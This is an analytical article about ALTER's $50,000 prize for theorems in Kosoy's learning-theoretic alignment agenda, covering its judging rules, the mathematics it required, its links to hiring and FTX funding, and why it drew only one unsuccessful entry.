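| 4, 4, 4, 0 | 12 | Yes |
| 4, 4, 3, 0 | 11 | No |
| 3, 3, 3, 2 | 11 | No |

No judge could block an entry alone, because an entry with one 0 could still pass if the other three judges all gave it a 4. Any two judges could block an entry by giving it less than 4 points between them, because the other two could add at most 8. Kosoy and Appel, who knew the theory best, could therefore have blocked any entry together. If they both gave an entry a 4, it needed only 4 more points from Shimi and Filan combined.

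Assuming that judges gave only whole numbers, four scores with five possible values each can combine in 625 ways. Of these, 70, or about 11%, add up to at least 12 and pass. That percentage isn't an entrant's chance of winning, because judges who read the same proof will tend to agree about it, and a good entry is much more likely to get four high scores than if the scores were random.

The rules did not define a score of 3 or 4, so the threshold was an exact number on a vague scale. They also did not specify how the scores related to the two-part test. An entry might contain a difficult, relevant theorem and still get 11 points. ALTER called the four earlier results substantial but didn't say they would have scored 12, so an entrant who matched them could not be sure of winning.

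### Who could enter, and with what

An entry could be a post or series of posts on LessWrong, a discussion site where many alignment researchers publish, or a paper on the preprint server arXiv. In the comments on ALTER's announcement, Kosoy told a reader that work also submitted to an academic journal or conference would qualify, since the contest was "not a publication venue".

Teams could enter, and a winning team would split the money equally unless its members agreed otherwise. The rules barred ALTER's board members, anyone ALTER employed or supported, the judges, and the judges' romantic partners and first-degree relatives. A team was disqualified if any of its authors was barred.

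These exclusions removed the most obvious conflicts of interest, but also the people most likely to win, since Kosoy and Appel had written all four reference results between them. The rule about teams also meant that a newcomer who took on Appel as an expert co-author would have lost the chance to win $50,000.

Entrants who weren't sure their research was eligible could send Kosoy a proposal, and she expected to be available to comment on well-written ones. This reduced the risk of spending months on something the judges would consider off topic, but entrants couldn't find out this way whether the finished theorem would seem difficult enough.

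### Compared with a bounty on a conjecture

ALTER could instead have published exact mathematical statements and offered money for proofs. The Clay Mathematics Institute did this in 2000, offering a million dollars for solving each of seven problems. Judges of such a bounty mainly have to decide whether a proof is correct, and experts can usually agree on that even if they disagree about how important or surprising the result is.

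Only one item on ALTER's list, the one about superrationality, mentioned conjectures, and it only asked entrants to study them. The other items asked entrants to investigate properties, build models or develop a theory. A mathematician could check that a proof was correct before submitting it, but could only guess whether the judges would find it difficult, relevant and better than every other entry. The second-best entry would win nothing, however good it was.

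Some questions in the agenda were precise enough for a bounty. For instance, one question in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* is whether several variants of the agency measure are approximately equal. But the article's conjecture about inferring an agent's goals proved false as stated. A bounty for proving it would have been impossible to win, and a bounty for either proving or disproving it would have paid for a simple counterexample. ALTER's judges could ignore an easy refutation of a badly worded conjecture and reward someone who found the right version and proved it.

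A more important advantage is that ALTER could reward a new definition. In the theory of traps, for example, entrants had to find suitable assumptions before they could know which theorem to aim for. A sponsor can't offer a bounty for proving a statement that no one can yet write down. The same was true of infradistributions before Appel and Kosoy defined them. Kosoy describes working this way herself. She starts from plausible assumptions and tries to build a theory, then looks at whether it is rich, explains things, connects with other fields and is useful in practice. Each counts as evidence for the theory, but a judge can't assess any of them with a simple yes-or-no test.

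The fixed deadline also gave entrants just over a year to work, with nothing to gain by rushing to finish before a rival. A bounty, by contrast, usually goes to whoever finishes first. One reader welcomed the long notice, having often heard of alignment contests only after they had closed.

Difficulty is the most doubtful part of the test. A theorem can be hard to prove because it is deep or because the definitions behind it are clumsy, and some important theorems have short proofs. Someone who found an easy proof of a very useful fact would have failed the first condition and could have won only by also offering a new definition. Imperceptible rewards, for example, are worth studying because people care about things they do not see, regardless of how long Kosoy's proofs are.

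Entries also had to be relevant, but only to the topic. An entrant could have proved a hard theorem about infra-Bayesian logic that brought nobody closer to building a safe AI. Kosoy defends the whole agenda by arguing that any fundamental question about agency bears on alignment, and she would probably give the same answer here. Readers who accept this argument can treat relevance to a topic as nearly sufficient, but for others an award would have shown progress in Kosoy's theory and not necessarily in AI safety.

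The judges' closeness to the work is another weakness. Two of the four judges produced all the reference results. They had worked together for years, and the *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes a 2016 paper they wrote together. Filan was more independent, though he commented on a draft of Kosoy's 2023 overview. Such a panel might undervalue an approach unlike its own. Outsiders would have had little chance of noticing, because the scores were private and there was no promise to publish reasons.

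A panel of outsiders would have struggled to tell whether a new definition in infra-Bayesianism was unexpected, because very few people knew the theory well. Outsiders could have assessed difficulty more easily. A learning theorist with no connection to the agenda could have compared an entrant's proof with published work in the field, and including one on the panel would have made its verdict more convincing to people who did not already share Kosoy's view of what mattered.

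## The mathematics an entrant needed

Few people study all the fields that ALTER's list draws on. A specialist in computational complexity might have been ready to work on traps without ever having studied infinite-dimensional convex sets, and a functional analyst might never have seen a regret bound. The table lists the main fields each topic draws on.

| Topic | Main fields | What an entrant would use them for |
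|---|---|---|
| Traps | Regret theory, computational complexity | Stating what an agent can be expected to achieve, and proving that planning is fast or slow |
| Agency measure and value learning | Algorithmic information theory | Comparing the lengths of shortest programs |
| Population games | Game theory, topology | Finding fixed points and checking whether play approaches them |
| Superrationality | Game theory, Markov chains | Calculating how finite-state strategies do against each other in long games |
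| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Convex geometry, functional analysis | Extending the theory from finite sets to infinite ones |
| Infra-Bayesian logic | Functional analysis, mathematical logic | Giving each formula an infradistribution as its meaning |
| Turing reinforcement learning | Functional analysis, theory of computation | Learning what programs do by running some of them |

Kosoy's *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* recommends fifteen books and specifies chapters or parts for twelve of them. Some chapters suit a single topic. For Turing reinforcement learning, Kosoy suggested starting with the chapter in Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani's textbook on identifying an unknown automaton by asking questions about it. Oded Goldreich's book on computational complexity has a chapter on approximate solutions to hard problems, which is relevant to planning with traps.

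Several of the other books cover statistical learning theory, which studies how much data a learner needs. Suppose a spam filter considers 1,000 rules, one of which is always right, and picks any rule that fits the 231 random messages it has seen. A rule that is wrong about more than 5% of messages fits all 231 with a probability of less than 0.95²³¹, or about 0.000007. Even with 1,000 rules, the chance that any rule this bad survives is less than 1%. In general, to be wrong at most a fraction ε of the time, except with probability δ, a learner with N rules needs no more than about

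(1/ε) × ln(N/δ)

examples. Doubling the number of rules adds only about 14 examples here. The argument assumes that one of the rules is right, so it covers only the realizable case.

Regret theory deals with learners whose actions affect what happens next. One of the papers on the list, by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer, limits an agent's regret over T steps to roughly

D × S × √(A × T)

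where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, and D is the average time needed to get between the two states that are hardest to connect. In a world with a trap, D is infinite, because there is no way back, and the bound is useless. Someone who wanted to prove a theorem about traps would have needed to know proofs like this one well enough to see which steps fail.

### A route to infra-Bayesian logic

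Infra-Bayesian logic probably required the most preparation. Suppose a graduate who knows linear algebra, analysis and ordinary probability had chosen it.

An entrant would first have to learn why an infradistribution can be described either as a concave function or as a set of pairs (m, b). *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* (Diffractor, Parker and Garrod, 2022), a problem sheet on this, appeared sixteen days before ALTER announced the prize. Appel, who writes as Diffractor, thought that people could not learn to develop their own proofs just by reading the existing posts, so the problems lead readers to work out much of the basic theory themselves.

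The coin that lands heads with probability between 0.4 and 0.7 can illustrate the steps. Let x be the payoff if it lands heads and y the payoff if it lands tails. The worst-case value is

h(x, y) = min(0.4x + 0.6y, 0.7x + 0.3y)

The graph of each expression in the brackets is a plane, and h is the lower of the two planes at every point. The solutions that readers posted under *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* show how the sheet gets from a concave function to pairs (m, b):

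1. A function is affine if its value at any mix of two points is the same mix of its values at those points. The reader proves that every affine function is a linear function plus a constant.
2. Every continuous concave function is the lower edge of the affine functions that lie above it, as h is of its two planes. To prove this, the reader takes a point just above the graph. The region under the graph is convex, so a flat surface can separate the point from it. Points closer to the graph give surfaces closer to the function.
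3. The affine functions inherit properties of the concave one. If raising a payoff never lowers h, none of their slopes is negative. If h is at least 0 when all payoffs are 0, their constants are not negative either.
4. The reader repeats the argument for payoffs that depend on infinitely many possible outcomes.
5. The slopes of each affine function form a measure m, and its constant is b. For the coin, the slopes of the first plane are the probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and b is 0.

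The fourth step needs functional analysis. One reader proved the separation in step 2 by finding the point of the convex region closest to the point outside it, but noted that the proof works only in finitely many dimensions. In infinitely many, a bounded sequence of points may have no convergent subsequence. An example is an infinite sequence of payoff functions, each zero except for a spike of height 1, with no two spikes overlapping. Each function is at distance 1 from zero and from every other function. The Hahn–Banach theorem gives the separation without needing a closest point, and the Riesz representation theorem turns the slopes into a measure. Erwin Kreyszig's textbook, which is on Kosoy's list, covers versions of both theorems.

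An entrant could have avoided much of this by assuming only finitely many outcomes. For a coin, a pair (m, b) is then three numbers, and the theory becomes geometry in ordinary space. But an agent that acts forever has infinitely many possible histories, so results about its long-run behaviour usually need the infinite version of the theory.

An entrant would next have needed reinforcement learning, first the ordinary kind and then the infra-Bayesian kind. Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* teaches them in this order, going from environments, regret and traps to credal sets, and then to *supra-MDPs*, which are Markov decision processes where a credal set replaces the probabilities of the next state. These allow an agent to ignore details and still have a guarantee. Suppose a robot keeps track only of which room it is in, and each step takes it through the door with a probability between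 0.2 and 0.6, depending on where in the room it is standing. It can't calculate exactly how long it will take to leave on average, but the answer is at most five steps. Gelb's series didn't exist during the contest, so an entrant would have had to piece this together from the original posts and textbooks.

The graduate would also need logic. Kosoy wanted formulas that generalize about functions as well as objects. Logicians often write such formulas using the lambda calculus, the minimal programming language in her examples of Turing reinforcement learning. Her list includes a book on the lambda calculus and parts of Saunders Mac Lane's textbook on category theory, the study of how mathematical structures map to one another. *Infra-Bayesianism* also lists a post that connects the theory to domain theory, which computer scientists use to define what programs mean, including programs that never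 stop.

A graduate who knew none of this would have had to learn roughly four or five one-semester courses' worth of material before starting on a new theorem. Many pure mathematicians would already have known the functional analysis, but fewer would have known any reinforcement learning. An entrant who chose to work on traps could have skipped infra-Bayesianism and learned regret theory and complexity from standard textbooks.

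### How hard readers found the theory

Most of the evidence about difficulty concerns infra-Bayesianism, which accounts for about half of the list. Appel and Kosoy warned in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that their posts had "the math textbook issue", meaning that readers have to absorb many new concepts that build on each other and can't do so in one sitting. They organized a group reading on Discord to help. They also thought people with the right mathematical skills were more likely than usual to be able to contribute, because so much work was ready to start.

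Someone who wrote an explanatory guide in January 2021 had to keep consulting about twenty Wikipedia articles on the underlying mathematics and still struggled with the more abstract parts. In March 2022, Morgan Rogers told a forum of category theorists in *Infrabayesianism* that AI safety had a few very advanced mathematical frameworks that only a small number of people could currently use. Rogers was passing on Abram Demski's *Job Offering*, an advertisement for someone to explain infra-Bayesianism. One person who had given up on the original posts replied to the advertisement that they had searched for videos on the subject and found none.

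One reader of ALTER's announcement was excited to see the prize but said they were "far from good enough" to make any meaningful contribution. A reader who had repeatedly given up on infra-Bayesianism asked, in a comment on the August 2023 explanation *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, whether there was a better way to understand the theory than first learning topology and measure theory in full generality.

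These comments are weak evidence about the mathematicians ALTER hoped to attract. People who find a subject hard have more reason to write about it than people who find it easy, and some of these readers had no advanced training. Several readers worked through the exercises and posted solutions, so at least some people who made the effort could learn the basics.

The critical review of February 2023 is stronger evidence because its writer was a mathematician whom Kosoy had mentored. Even so, the reviewer did not come close to understanding the theory in real detail in three and a half months, more than a quarter of the contest's length. The reviewer advised newcomers to choose a problem and try to solve it in their own way for a while before reading the theory. That approach would have suited some entrants, since the prize also covered topics outside infra-Bayesianism, but anyone who wanted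 to prove a theorem about infradistributions would eventually have had to learn the existing definitions.

Some of the difficulty may have been unnecessary. *$500 Bounty/Contest*, published in March 2023, halfway through ALTER's contest, offered money for an explanation of infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. Its writer thought the theory was essentially a game against Murphy, the adversary in the maximin rule, and that Appel and Kosoy had rederived a lot of game theory in needlessly abstract terms. In game terms, for example, the set of environments is convex because Murphy can mix any two of them by choosing between them at random. According to a commenter, Kosoy had said in conversation that this view basically works and that she had a result about the equivalence.

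Many entrants would have found game theory a more familiar starting point, but they would still have needed some functional analysis, because games with infinitely many strategies raise the same problems about limits. They would also have had to learn how an infra-Bayesian agent updates, because the sketch in the bounty post covered only the choice of a policy.

Other readers added 980 dollars to the original 500-dollar bounty. Nobody wrote exactly what the sponsor had asked for, but *Result of the bounty contest to explain infra-Bayes* reports that David Matolcsi received 75% of the money, about 1,110 dollars, for a non-technical explanation. The sponsor called it the best conceptual account of the core ideas so far. It contained no mathematics, so an entrant could have used it to decide whether the subject was interesting but not to prove anything.

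### Learning materials before and after the deadline

When the contest opened, the main resources were the original posts, a few explanatory articles and the new problem sheet. A beginners' video series by people who had worked on the sheet followed five days later. Appel admitted that the problem sheet was rather distant from much of the later theory and planned more sheets. One reader suggested adding links to guides on writing proofs, since people without a background in mathematics might otherwise get stuck or wrongly think they had proved something.

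More introductions appeared as the deadline approached. Kosoy's overview of the agenda came out in April 2023, a week before Matolcsi's explanation. *Untangling Infrabayesianism*, about 12,000 words long with a lot of mathematics, followed on 1 August. With ten days left, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2023), in *An Elementary Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, tried to explain the subject at close to the level of a high-school probability class rather than a university class for mathematics students. It included simple exercises, but the answers were unfinished. None of this could have helped much with an entry due in September.

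Kosoy published her reading list in November 2023, after the contest had closed. She had already been sending a standard list privately to people who asked, but had not published it because many entries might not be the best sources and she had not read all of them from cover to cover. An entrant who wrote to her might have received a version of it, but others had no public guide to which textbook chapters mattered.

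In October 2024, she released video lectures on the agenda that she had given that year to researchers she was mentoring. They are for people who want to learn the whole programme, but leave out infra-Bayesian physicalism and Turing reinforcement learning.

In January 2025, Gergely Szucs and Kōshin announced an online course. Szucs, who worked at ALTER, had a doctorate in mathematics from Stanford and had spent two years working with Kosoy. Kōshin, of the Monastic Academy, handled the logistics. The course ran for six weeks in March and April, with an hour of lectures, an hour of discussion and about two hours of problems each week. It was for people with the skills of a university mathematics student, although they didn't need a degree or much knowledge of advanced fields. Applicants had to answer one fairly easy question and one hard one. The fee was 200 dollars, but ARIA, a British research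 funding agency, funded a full refund for anyone who completed the course.

Szucs had written a set of problems for a workshop in 2024, and the two organizers then decided to teach people what they needed to solve the problems. They soon realized this would take a long course. The six-week course was a trial that covered only the beginning of a path from classical learning theory to infra-Bayesianism. A student who attended every session and did all the problems would have spent about 24 hours and still not have reached the theory behind half of the prize topics.

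*Lectures on statistical learning theory for alignment*, which Kosoy posted in October 2025, consists of recorded lectures and homework discussions, with notes and assignments. The lectures are apparently from this course, since Szucs co-organized them. Kosoy recommended them to people who want to do research on the agenda but need to learn the background. The organizers had no plans to teach the course again.

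Appel and Kosoy no longer recommend their original posts as an introduction. They say the posts use obsolete notation and were not written to teach, and they direct newcomers to Gelb's series, most of which appeared in 2025. An entrant in 2022 had to start with the original posts. The lack of a better introduction mattered less to entrants working on traps, the agency measure or game theory, because good textbooks on the underlying mathematics had existed for years.

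### Help for contestants

ALTER did not promise entrants any guidance or mentorship, partly because it wanted to find researchers who could work without much of either. Besides sending Kosoy a research proposal, entrants could ask technical questions in the comments on her posts and Appel's, or on a Discord server where one of the two often answered. Anyone who entered in good faith could request an invitation to the server by emailing Kosoy a CV and other relevant background.

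This gave entrants direct access to Kosoy and Appel. It was probably most useful to someone with a specific question, such as whether a lemma was known or why a definition included a certain condition. A newcomer who did not know which parts of functional analysis to study would have needed a teacher or a syllabus, which the contest did not offer.

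## The prize as a way to hire researchers

Kosoy wrote in the announcement that her "foremost reason" for organizing the prize was to hire people to continue the agenda. She called this part of the offer the fast track. ALTER would consider any winning author who wanted a research post, without guaranteeing a job. If several were interested, ALTER would consider hiring at least one and quite likely all of them, depending on whether it could afford and support them.

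An employer can learn from a contest, but not from a job application, whether a researcher can work independently. An applicant's past theorems may come from a field where a supervisor chose the question and colleagues already knew the methods. Someone who won ALTER's prize would have found a question within Kosoy's agenda, learned the theory and produced something new, with little help. ALTER also risked little by running the contest. If an entrant worked for a year and failed, ALTER lost only the time its judges and Kosoy had spent on the entry, and the entrant bore the rest of the loss.

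The rule excluding anyone ALTER already employed or supported makes sense for hiring, since ALTER didn't need a contest to discover those people. Other rules suited hiring less well. The fast track covered only the winners, so someone who scored 13 and lost to a 14 had no claim to be considered, and neither did someone whose entry was the best but scored 11. An employer looking for rare skills would probably want to talk to both. ALTER was free to approach them, but they couldn't count on it. Team entries were also harder to interpret, since a theorem by three people doesn't show which of them could have proved it alone.

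### The job advertised in 2022

ALTER had already tried ordinary hiring. On 19 April 2022, five months before it announced the prize, Kosoy published an advertisement titled *Hiring a mathematician to work on the learning-theoretic AI alignment agenda*. It required candidates to have proved original theorems and offered a salary of $60,000 to $180,000 a year. It also listed ten open problems, which included seven of the eight prize topics, all except superrationality.

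The contest therefore required much the same work as the job, but an employee would earn a salary while attempting the problems, whereas a contestant had to make substantial progress on one before receiving any money. The prize was also smaller than the lowest annual salary for the job.

Applicants for the job had to have already proved an original theorem, whereas a student could have won the prize with their first. Established mathematicians could apply for the job on the strength of earlier work, which didn't count toward the prize.

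A candidate had accepted the job by 12 June, less than eight weeks after the advertisement. ALTER expected the new researcher to start in September or October. Kosoy posted the prize on the Effective Altruism Forum on 18 September, before she could have known how the appointment would turn out. The contest was therefore a way to find more researchers, not a response to problems with the first hire.

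### The FTX grants

The money for the job came from the Future Fund, part of FTX's charitable arm. The fund launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022). The Future Fund said its main aim that year was to test new ways to fund projects. One was regranting, in which people outside the fund's staff recommended grants.

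ALTER received two grants from the Future Fund. One was meant to cover most of its operations, policy work, conferences and grants to others for 18 months. The other was a regrant to hire the mathematician. EA Forum's *Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience* puts the total at $320,000, about 0.2% of what the fund had awarded by September. The million-shekel donation that eJewishPhilanthropy reported may be the same money, since a million shekels was worth more in dollars in the spring of 2022 than in December. That article connected the donation with ALTER's campaign for iodized salt and didn't mention the mathematician.

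FTX and dozens of affiliated companies filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, within weeks of the researcher's planned start date. The Times of Israel reported in *Collapse of crypto exchange FTX endangers founder’s philanthropic gifts* that even charities that had already received their grants could not be sure of keeping them. Manheim told eJewishPhilanthropy that he was treating the money as lost and was unwilling to spend money that might otherwise compensate people FTX had defrauded. ALTER stopped several projects it had started or planned.

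After the bankruptcy, ALTER's Israeli bank also barred it from receiving money from international organizations because it had taken money from FTX, so ALTER couldn't collect grants that others had already promised. These probably included one from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which had tentatively awarded ALTER a substantial grant in the first half of 2022. In June 2022, ALTER had expected its funding to last through 2024. In January 2023, it expected the funding to last only until the end of 2023, and only if the blocked grants arrived. It was also looking for money to replace the mathematician's grant.

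ALTER kept the prize going, but it didn't specify in the announcement or in its 2022 and 2023 updates where the 50,000 dollars would have come from. When ALTER announced the prize, it may have intended to use FTX money, since the larger grant allowed for grants to others. By January it had set that money aside. The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant is a more likely source, because ALTER had planned to keep part of it in reserve for promising opportunities. Or ALTER may have had no particular source in mind and planned to pay any winner from its general funds.

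The shortage of money made the fast track less certain than the prize. In January 2023, ALTER expected its funds to run out three months after the contest's deadline, about when a winner might have started work. But in June, ALTER reported that it had largely resolved its banking problems. It also had a promise of money for one researcher from a donor lottery, in which donors pool their money and one of them, chosen at random, decides where it goes. ALTER was already recruiting for that post with almost four months of the contest left, so someone who had not entered could have taken the job before the judges chose a winner.

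ALTER eventually settled with FTX's bankruptcy estate and returned the unspent money. In December 2023, ALTER wrote that this excluded about a third of the initial grant, which it had spent or committed before the bankruptcy. If the initial grant was the full $320,000, ALTER returned a little over $210,000.

### The first hire and the case for guidance

In January 2023, ALTER was "excited about potential progress" from its new mathematician. Five months later, it listed the hire among its challenges and missteps, calling it "not as successful as hoped". Kosoy planned to give future researchers more guidance and more of her time, and to hire people only once their concrete research plans were clear. ALTER also wanted a research manager, a position it called critical, but had no money for one.

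This assessment appeared while the contest was still running, and it seems to conflict with the contest's design. ALTER had concluded that a researcher it chose and paid needed more support, while the contest was meant to find people who needed very little. But the disappointing result could equally be an argument for contests, because the mathematician got the job through an application. A record of original theorems had not been enough to predict success on Kosoy's problems, and a winning entry would have been much more direct evidence of the ability to work on them.

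Both arguments can be right, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 40 mathematicians with similar records are interested in the agenda. Four could produce good results alone, another 16 could do so with regular guidance, and 20 would not succeed either way. An employer can't tell from their applications which group each one belongs to.

| How the employer finds and supports a researcher | Chance that a hire succeeds | Mathematicians who could succeed |
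|---|---|---|
| Applications, little guidance | 10% | 4 |
| Applications, regular guidance | 50% | 20 |
| Contest without guidance | Close to 100% | At most 4 |

The contest is the most reliable way to choose a person, but it misses the 16 who would have done well with a mentor. The four who can do original research alone may not enter either, because such people usually have other things to work on. Whether the contest was a sensible way to hire therefore depends on how many good mathematicians can work alone. If most need guidance at first, it excludes most of the people ALTER would want to hire.

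Infra-Bayesianism was difficult even for the mathematician who wrote a critical review of it in 2023, which suggests that many people need guidance. But learning a difficult theory and proving new things with it are different skills, so someone who starts slowly may later work well alone. A contest with a fixed deadline can't show whether someone needs constant help or only six months of teaching.

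We can conclude very little from the first hire alone. If half of the mathematicians ALTER might hire would succeed without much guidance, the chance that a single hire fails is 50%. If only a tenth would succeed, it is 90%. One failure therefore favours the lower estimate by 0.9 to 0.5, or less than two to one.

The circumstances were also unusual, because FTX collapsed soon after the researcher was due to start and ALTER had to look for other funding for the position. ALTER did not explain what had gone wrong. The researcher may have needed more help, chosen an unproductive problem or had too little time. ALTER made its assessment at most nine months after the planned start, and new mathematical theories often take longer than that, particularly when the researcher has to learn a new field first.

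Kosoy's plan to hire people after understanding their concrete plans is easier to reconcile with the contest. Entrants could send her research proposals, which would have let her see how they chose a problem and meant to approach it, but a proposal alone could not lead to a job through the fast track. A winning entry would have shown that its author had carried out one good plan, but not necessarily that the author had another, which matters more for a long-term post.

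Kosoy also tried to bring in researchers through mentorship during the contest, working with people in the winter 2022 cohort of MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. By the time she published *Agent foundations track in MATS* in 2023, one of her mentees had a long-term position working on the agenda, though this is also a single case.

She later designed her own programme, which differed from the contest in almost every respect. In *Gauging interest for a learning theoretic agenda mentorship*, she proposed choosing two to four people, partly through a mathematics test, and paying them a stipend for three months. They would choose projects from her list and have weekly video calls with her. A typical project would be to explain an existing idea in more detail or more rigorously, possibly with some basic proofs, which is a much lower standard than the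 prize's. The best participants would become leading candidates for further grants or research positions.

Applicants would have needed experience proving original theorems, as in the 2022 advertisement. The main change was that Kosoy would have judged them by how they worked with her over a summer instead of by what they finished alone. This would have told her more about people who improve with guidance, but it would also have required stipends, travel money and much of her time, whether or not anyone produced a good result. She cancelled the programme for that year because she could not get the funding.

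## One submission and no award

While the contest was open, a reader of Kosoy's announcement asked where to find existing submissions. She replied that there were none so far and that she expected any entries to appear in the "prize claims" section of a page she linked to. After the deadline, a reader who had followed the link asked whether nobody had ever entered. Kosoy replied that ALTER had received "exactly one submission" and that it "was judged insufficient to merit the prize".

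ALTER has not published the entrant's name, the entry's topic or its reasons for making no award. It had promised only to announce a winner, and there was none. The entry may well be public, since the rules required a LessWrong post or an arXiv paper, but ALTER has not identified it.

Kosoy also did not say who judged the entry. She may have rejected it herself when choosing finalists, or the full panel may have given it fewer than 12 points. The rejection is poor evidence about how hard the problems were, because an entry with 11 points would have narrowly missed an award and come from someone worth hiring, while one rejected at the first stage might have had little to do with the agenda.

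We can learn more from the small number of entries, though not how many people tried. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, once ran a prize that ended without a valid entry. Silvanovich (2017) reported that some teams and individuals had nevertheless told the organizers they were working on it. ALTER has not published how many people sent Kosoy proposals or asked to join the Discord server. If dozens did and then gave up, the problems were probably too hard or the year too short. If nobody did, the offer failed to interest people.

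### What an entry was worth

In April 2022, ALTER advertised salaries of 60,000 to 180,000 dollars a year, based on what American academics earn from the lowest rank to the highest. These salaries give a rough estimate of what a mathematician's time is worth. At the lowest salary, six months of work is worth 30,000 dollars, so the money alone justifies it only for someone with more than a 60% chance of winning 50,000 dollars. At the highest salary, six months is worth 90,000 dollars, so even someone certain to win would lose 40,000.

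The table gives the chance of winning at which the prize money just covers the entrant's time.

| Full-time work on the entry | At $60,000 a year | At $120,000 a year | At $180,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 3 months | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| 6 months | 60% | Never covered | Never covered |
| 12 months | Never covered | Never covered | Never covered |

Two people who each spent six months on a joint entry could not have covered their time at any of these salaries.

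A newcomer had little reason to expect a 60% chance of winning. Researchers who set out to prove a new theorem often don't know whether it is true, and an entrant also had to guess whether four judges would find the result difficult enough. Any prize money would come only after the deadline, so someone without savings or another income could not have afforded to do the work even with a good chance of winning.

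This calculation leaves out several benefits, including the possible job. Suppose a winner has an even chance of getting the research post and values it at 50,000 dollars more than the alternatives. That adds 25,000 dollars to the value of winning, so the required chance for six months of work at the lowest salary falls from 60% to 30,000/75,000, or 40%. Entrants could also publish their work elsewhere. If a publishable paper is worth half the time it took, whether or not it wins, the required chance falls again, to 20%. These figures are invented, but with benefits like these, a young mathematician who wanted to work on alignment could reasonably have entered with much less than a 60% chance of winning. People who thought the research might help prevent a catastrophe also had a reason to enter besides pay.

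The prize was an excellent offer for anyone whose work was already under way. Someone with a nearly finished theorem might have needed two weeks to write it up. That time is worth about 2,300 dollars at the lowest salary, so a 5% chance of winning would have justified the effort, or 14% at the highest salary. But few people outside ALTER were working on these problems, and the rules barred most of the people who knew the problems best.

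### Why so few people entered

The rules excluded Kosoy, Appel and the mathematician ALTER had hired in 2022, but a few other people also knew the agenda. In *Agent foundations track in MATS*, Kosoy linked to three pieces by researchers she had mentored in the winter 2022 cohort and mentioned a fourth, which she considered the most impressive. These researchers were free to enter unless ALTER was supporting them, but the contest received only one submission, so at least three of the four pieces were not entered. The fourth was still unpublished a month after the deadline, so it did not qualify in that form. The others may have been too modest for the contest.

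The same four pieces of work are the best evidence that the lack of mentorship mattered. A small group with a mentor produced all of them, while the contest drew one entry from everyone eligible. This suggests that some people were willing to work on the agenda when they had regular access to Kosoy. The comparison is not a fair test, because the mentored researchers had passed a selection process and did not have to meet the prize's standard.

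ALTER was also looking for a rare kind of person. According to a reply under its job advertisement, the post was for people "already able to contribute at a very high level". When a reader asked whom ALTER would pick if it could have anyone, the answer was perhaps Maria-Florina Balcan or Constantinos Daskalakis, both leading computer scientists with tenured posts. Another commenter was sure that each earned at least 150,000 dollars a year, and at that salary the whole prize equalled four months' pay.

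At the other end, two of the people interested in the job had bachelor's degrees in mathematics but had not yet done research at that level. People with both the interest and the skill also had other programmes to choose from. *Public Call for Interest in Mathematical Alignment* names six besides Kosoy's and describes the people working on them as scattered.

Still, some qualified people were available. ALTER had filled the salaried post in less than eight weeks, so a salary attracted at least one mathematician with original theorems to much the same problems, though hiring that person also removed a possible entrant. A shortage of mathematicians explains why there were not 40 entries, but the terms of the prize probably explain part of why there was only one entry rather than a handful.

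The late arrival of good teaching material is a weaker explanation, because it mattered little for topics such as traps and superrationality. If it had been the main obstacle, entries on these topics should have outnumbered the rest, but there was at most one.

Specialists in complexity or game theory may not have heard of the prize. Kosoy announced it on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum and linked to it from her 2023 overview of the agenda, and ALTER mentioned it in its update that January. Ten days after the announcement, someone linked to it in a comment below a special issue of the ML Safety Newsletter about prizes. The issue covered six other contests but not ALTER's. Five of the six offered a total of $1.125 million, and the smallest of these five offered $50,000, the same as ALTER. Most of them called for skills in machine learning, which far more people have than can prove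 theorems about infradistributions.

Regular readers of the alignment forums had more than a year to notice ALTER's offer, so poor publicity can't explain why almost none of them entered. It could explain why no outsiders entered, since a mathematician who did not already follow alignment research would probably never have seen these pages.

### The AI Alignment Prize

An earlier contest shows how much the required work affects the number of entries. Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano started the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. They received over 40 entries in two months and raised the total prize money from $5,000 to $15,000, according to their *Announcement* of the first winners. Mowshowitz and Slepnev reported that the number of participants had dropped to 12 by the third round. The fourth round drew 10 entries, and they ended the prize in their January 2019 *Announcement*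 of its winners.

| Contest | Time open | Money awarded | Entries or participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, first round | 2 months | $15,000 to six winners | Over 40 |
| AI Alignment Prize, third round | 2½ months | $10,000 to two winners | 12 |
| AI Alignment Prize, fourth round | 5½ months | $20,000 in four prizes | 10 |
| ALTER's prize | Just over a year | None of the $50,000 | 1 |

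The money awarded per entry rose from less than $400 in the first round to $2,000 in the fourth, while the number of entries fell by three quarters. One participant thought that about 30 people had tried early on and given up because the winning work looked more polished than anything they could produce. One organizer thought the prize had offered too little money and prestige. He added that people usually won't work for a chance of money unless the sum is enormous.

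ALTER offered more money than the three rounds in the table paid out in total, but it received only one entry. It also demanded much more, so this doesn't prove that larger prizes fail. The AI Alignment Prize accepted essays, and some people could write a strong one in their spare time. The second of the third round's two winners had developed his idea during walks, showers and boring classes, for perhaps 5 to 10 hours a week over a few months, while doing coursework and unrelated research. Someone who worked at that pace throughout ALTER's contest would have put in 270 to 540 hours, or about 7 to 14 full-time weeks. The critical reviewer of 2023 had spent longer than that just studying infra-Bayesianism.

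Kosoy won the first prize in the third round, $7,500, for the original 2018 description of the learning-theoretic agenda. She later wrote, in the discussion below the final announcement, that without the prize she would probably have written the essay much later or not at all. She was usually reluctant to publish anything without non-trivial theorems, but felt that this kind of essay would suit the contest. In hindsight, she thought the essay had been worth the time regardless of the prize.

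Kosoy had therefore seen for herself that a prize could lead to useful work. But she already knew the subject when she entered, and the contest gave her a reason to write down what she knew. ALTER's entrants mostly had to learn it first. Her essay would probably not have won ALTER's prize, since it explained a research programme and did not prove a difficult theorem about it.

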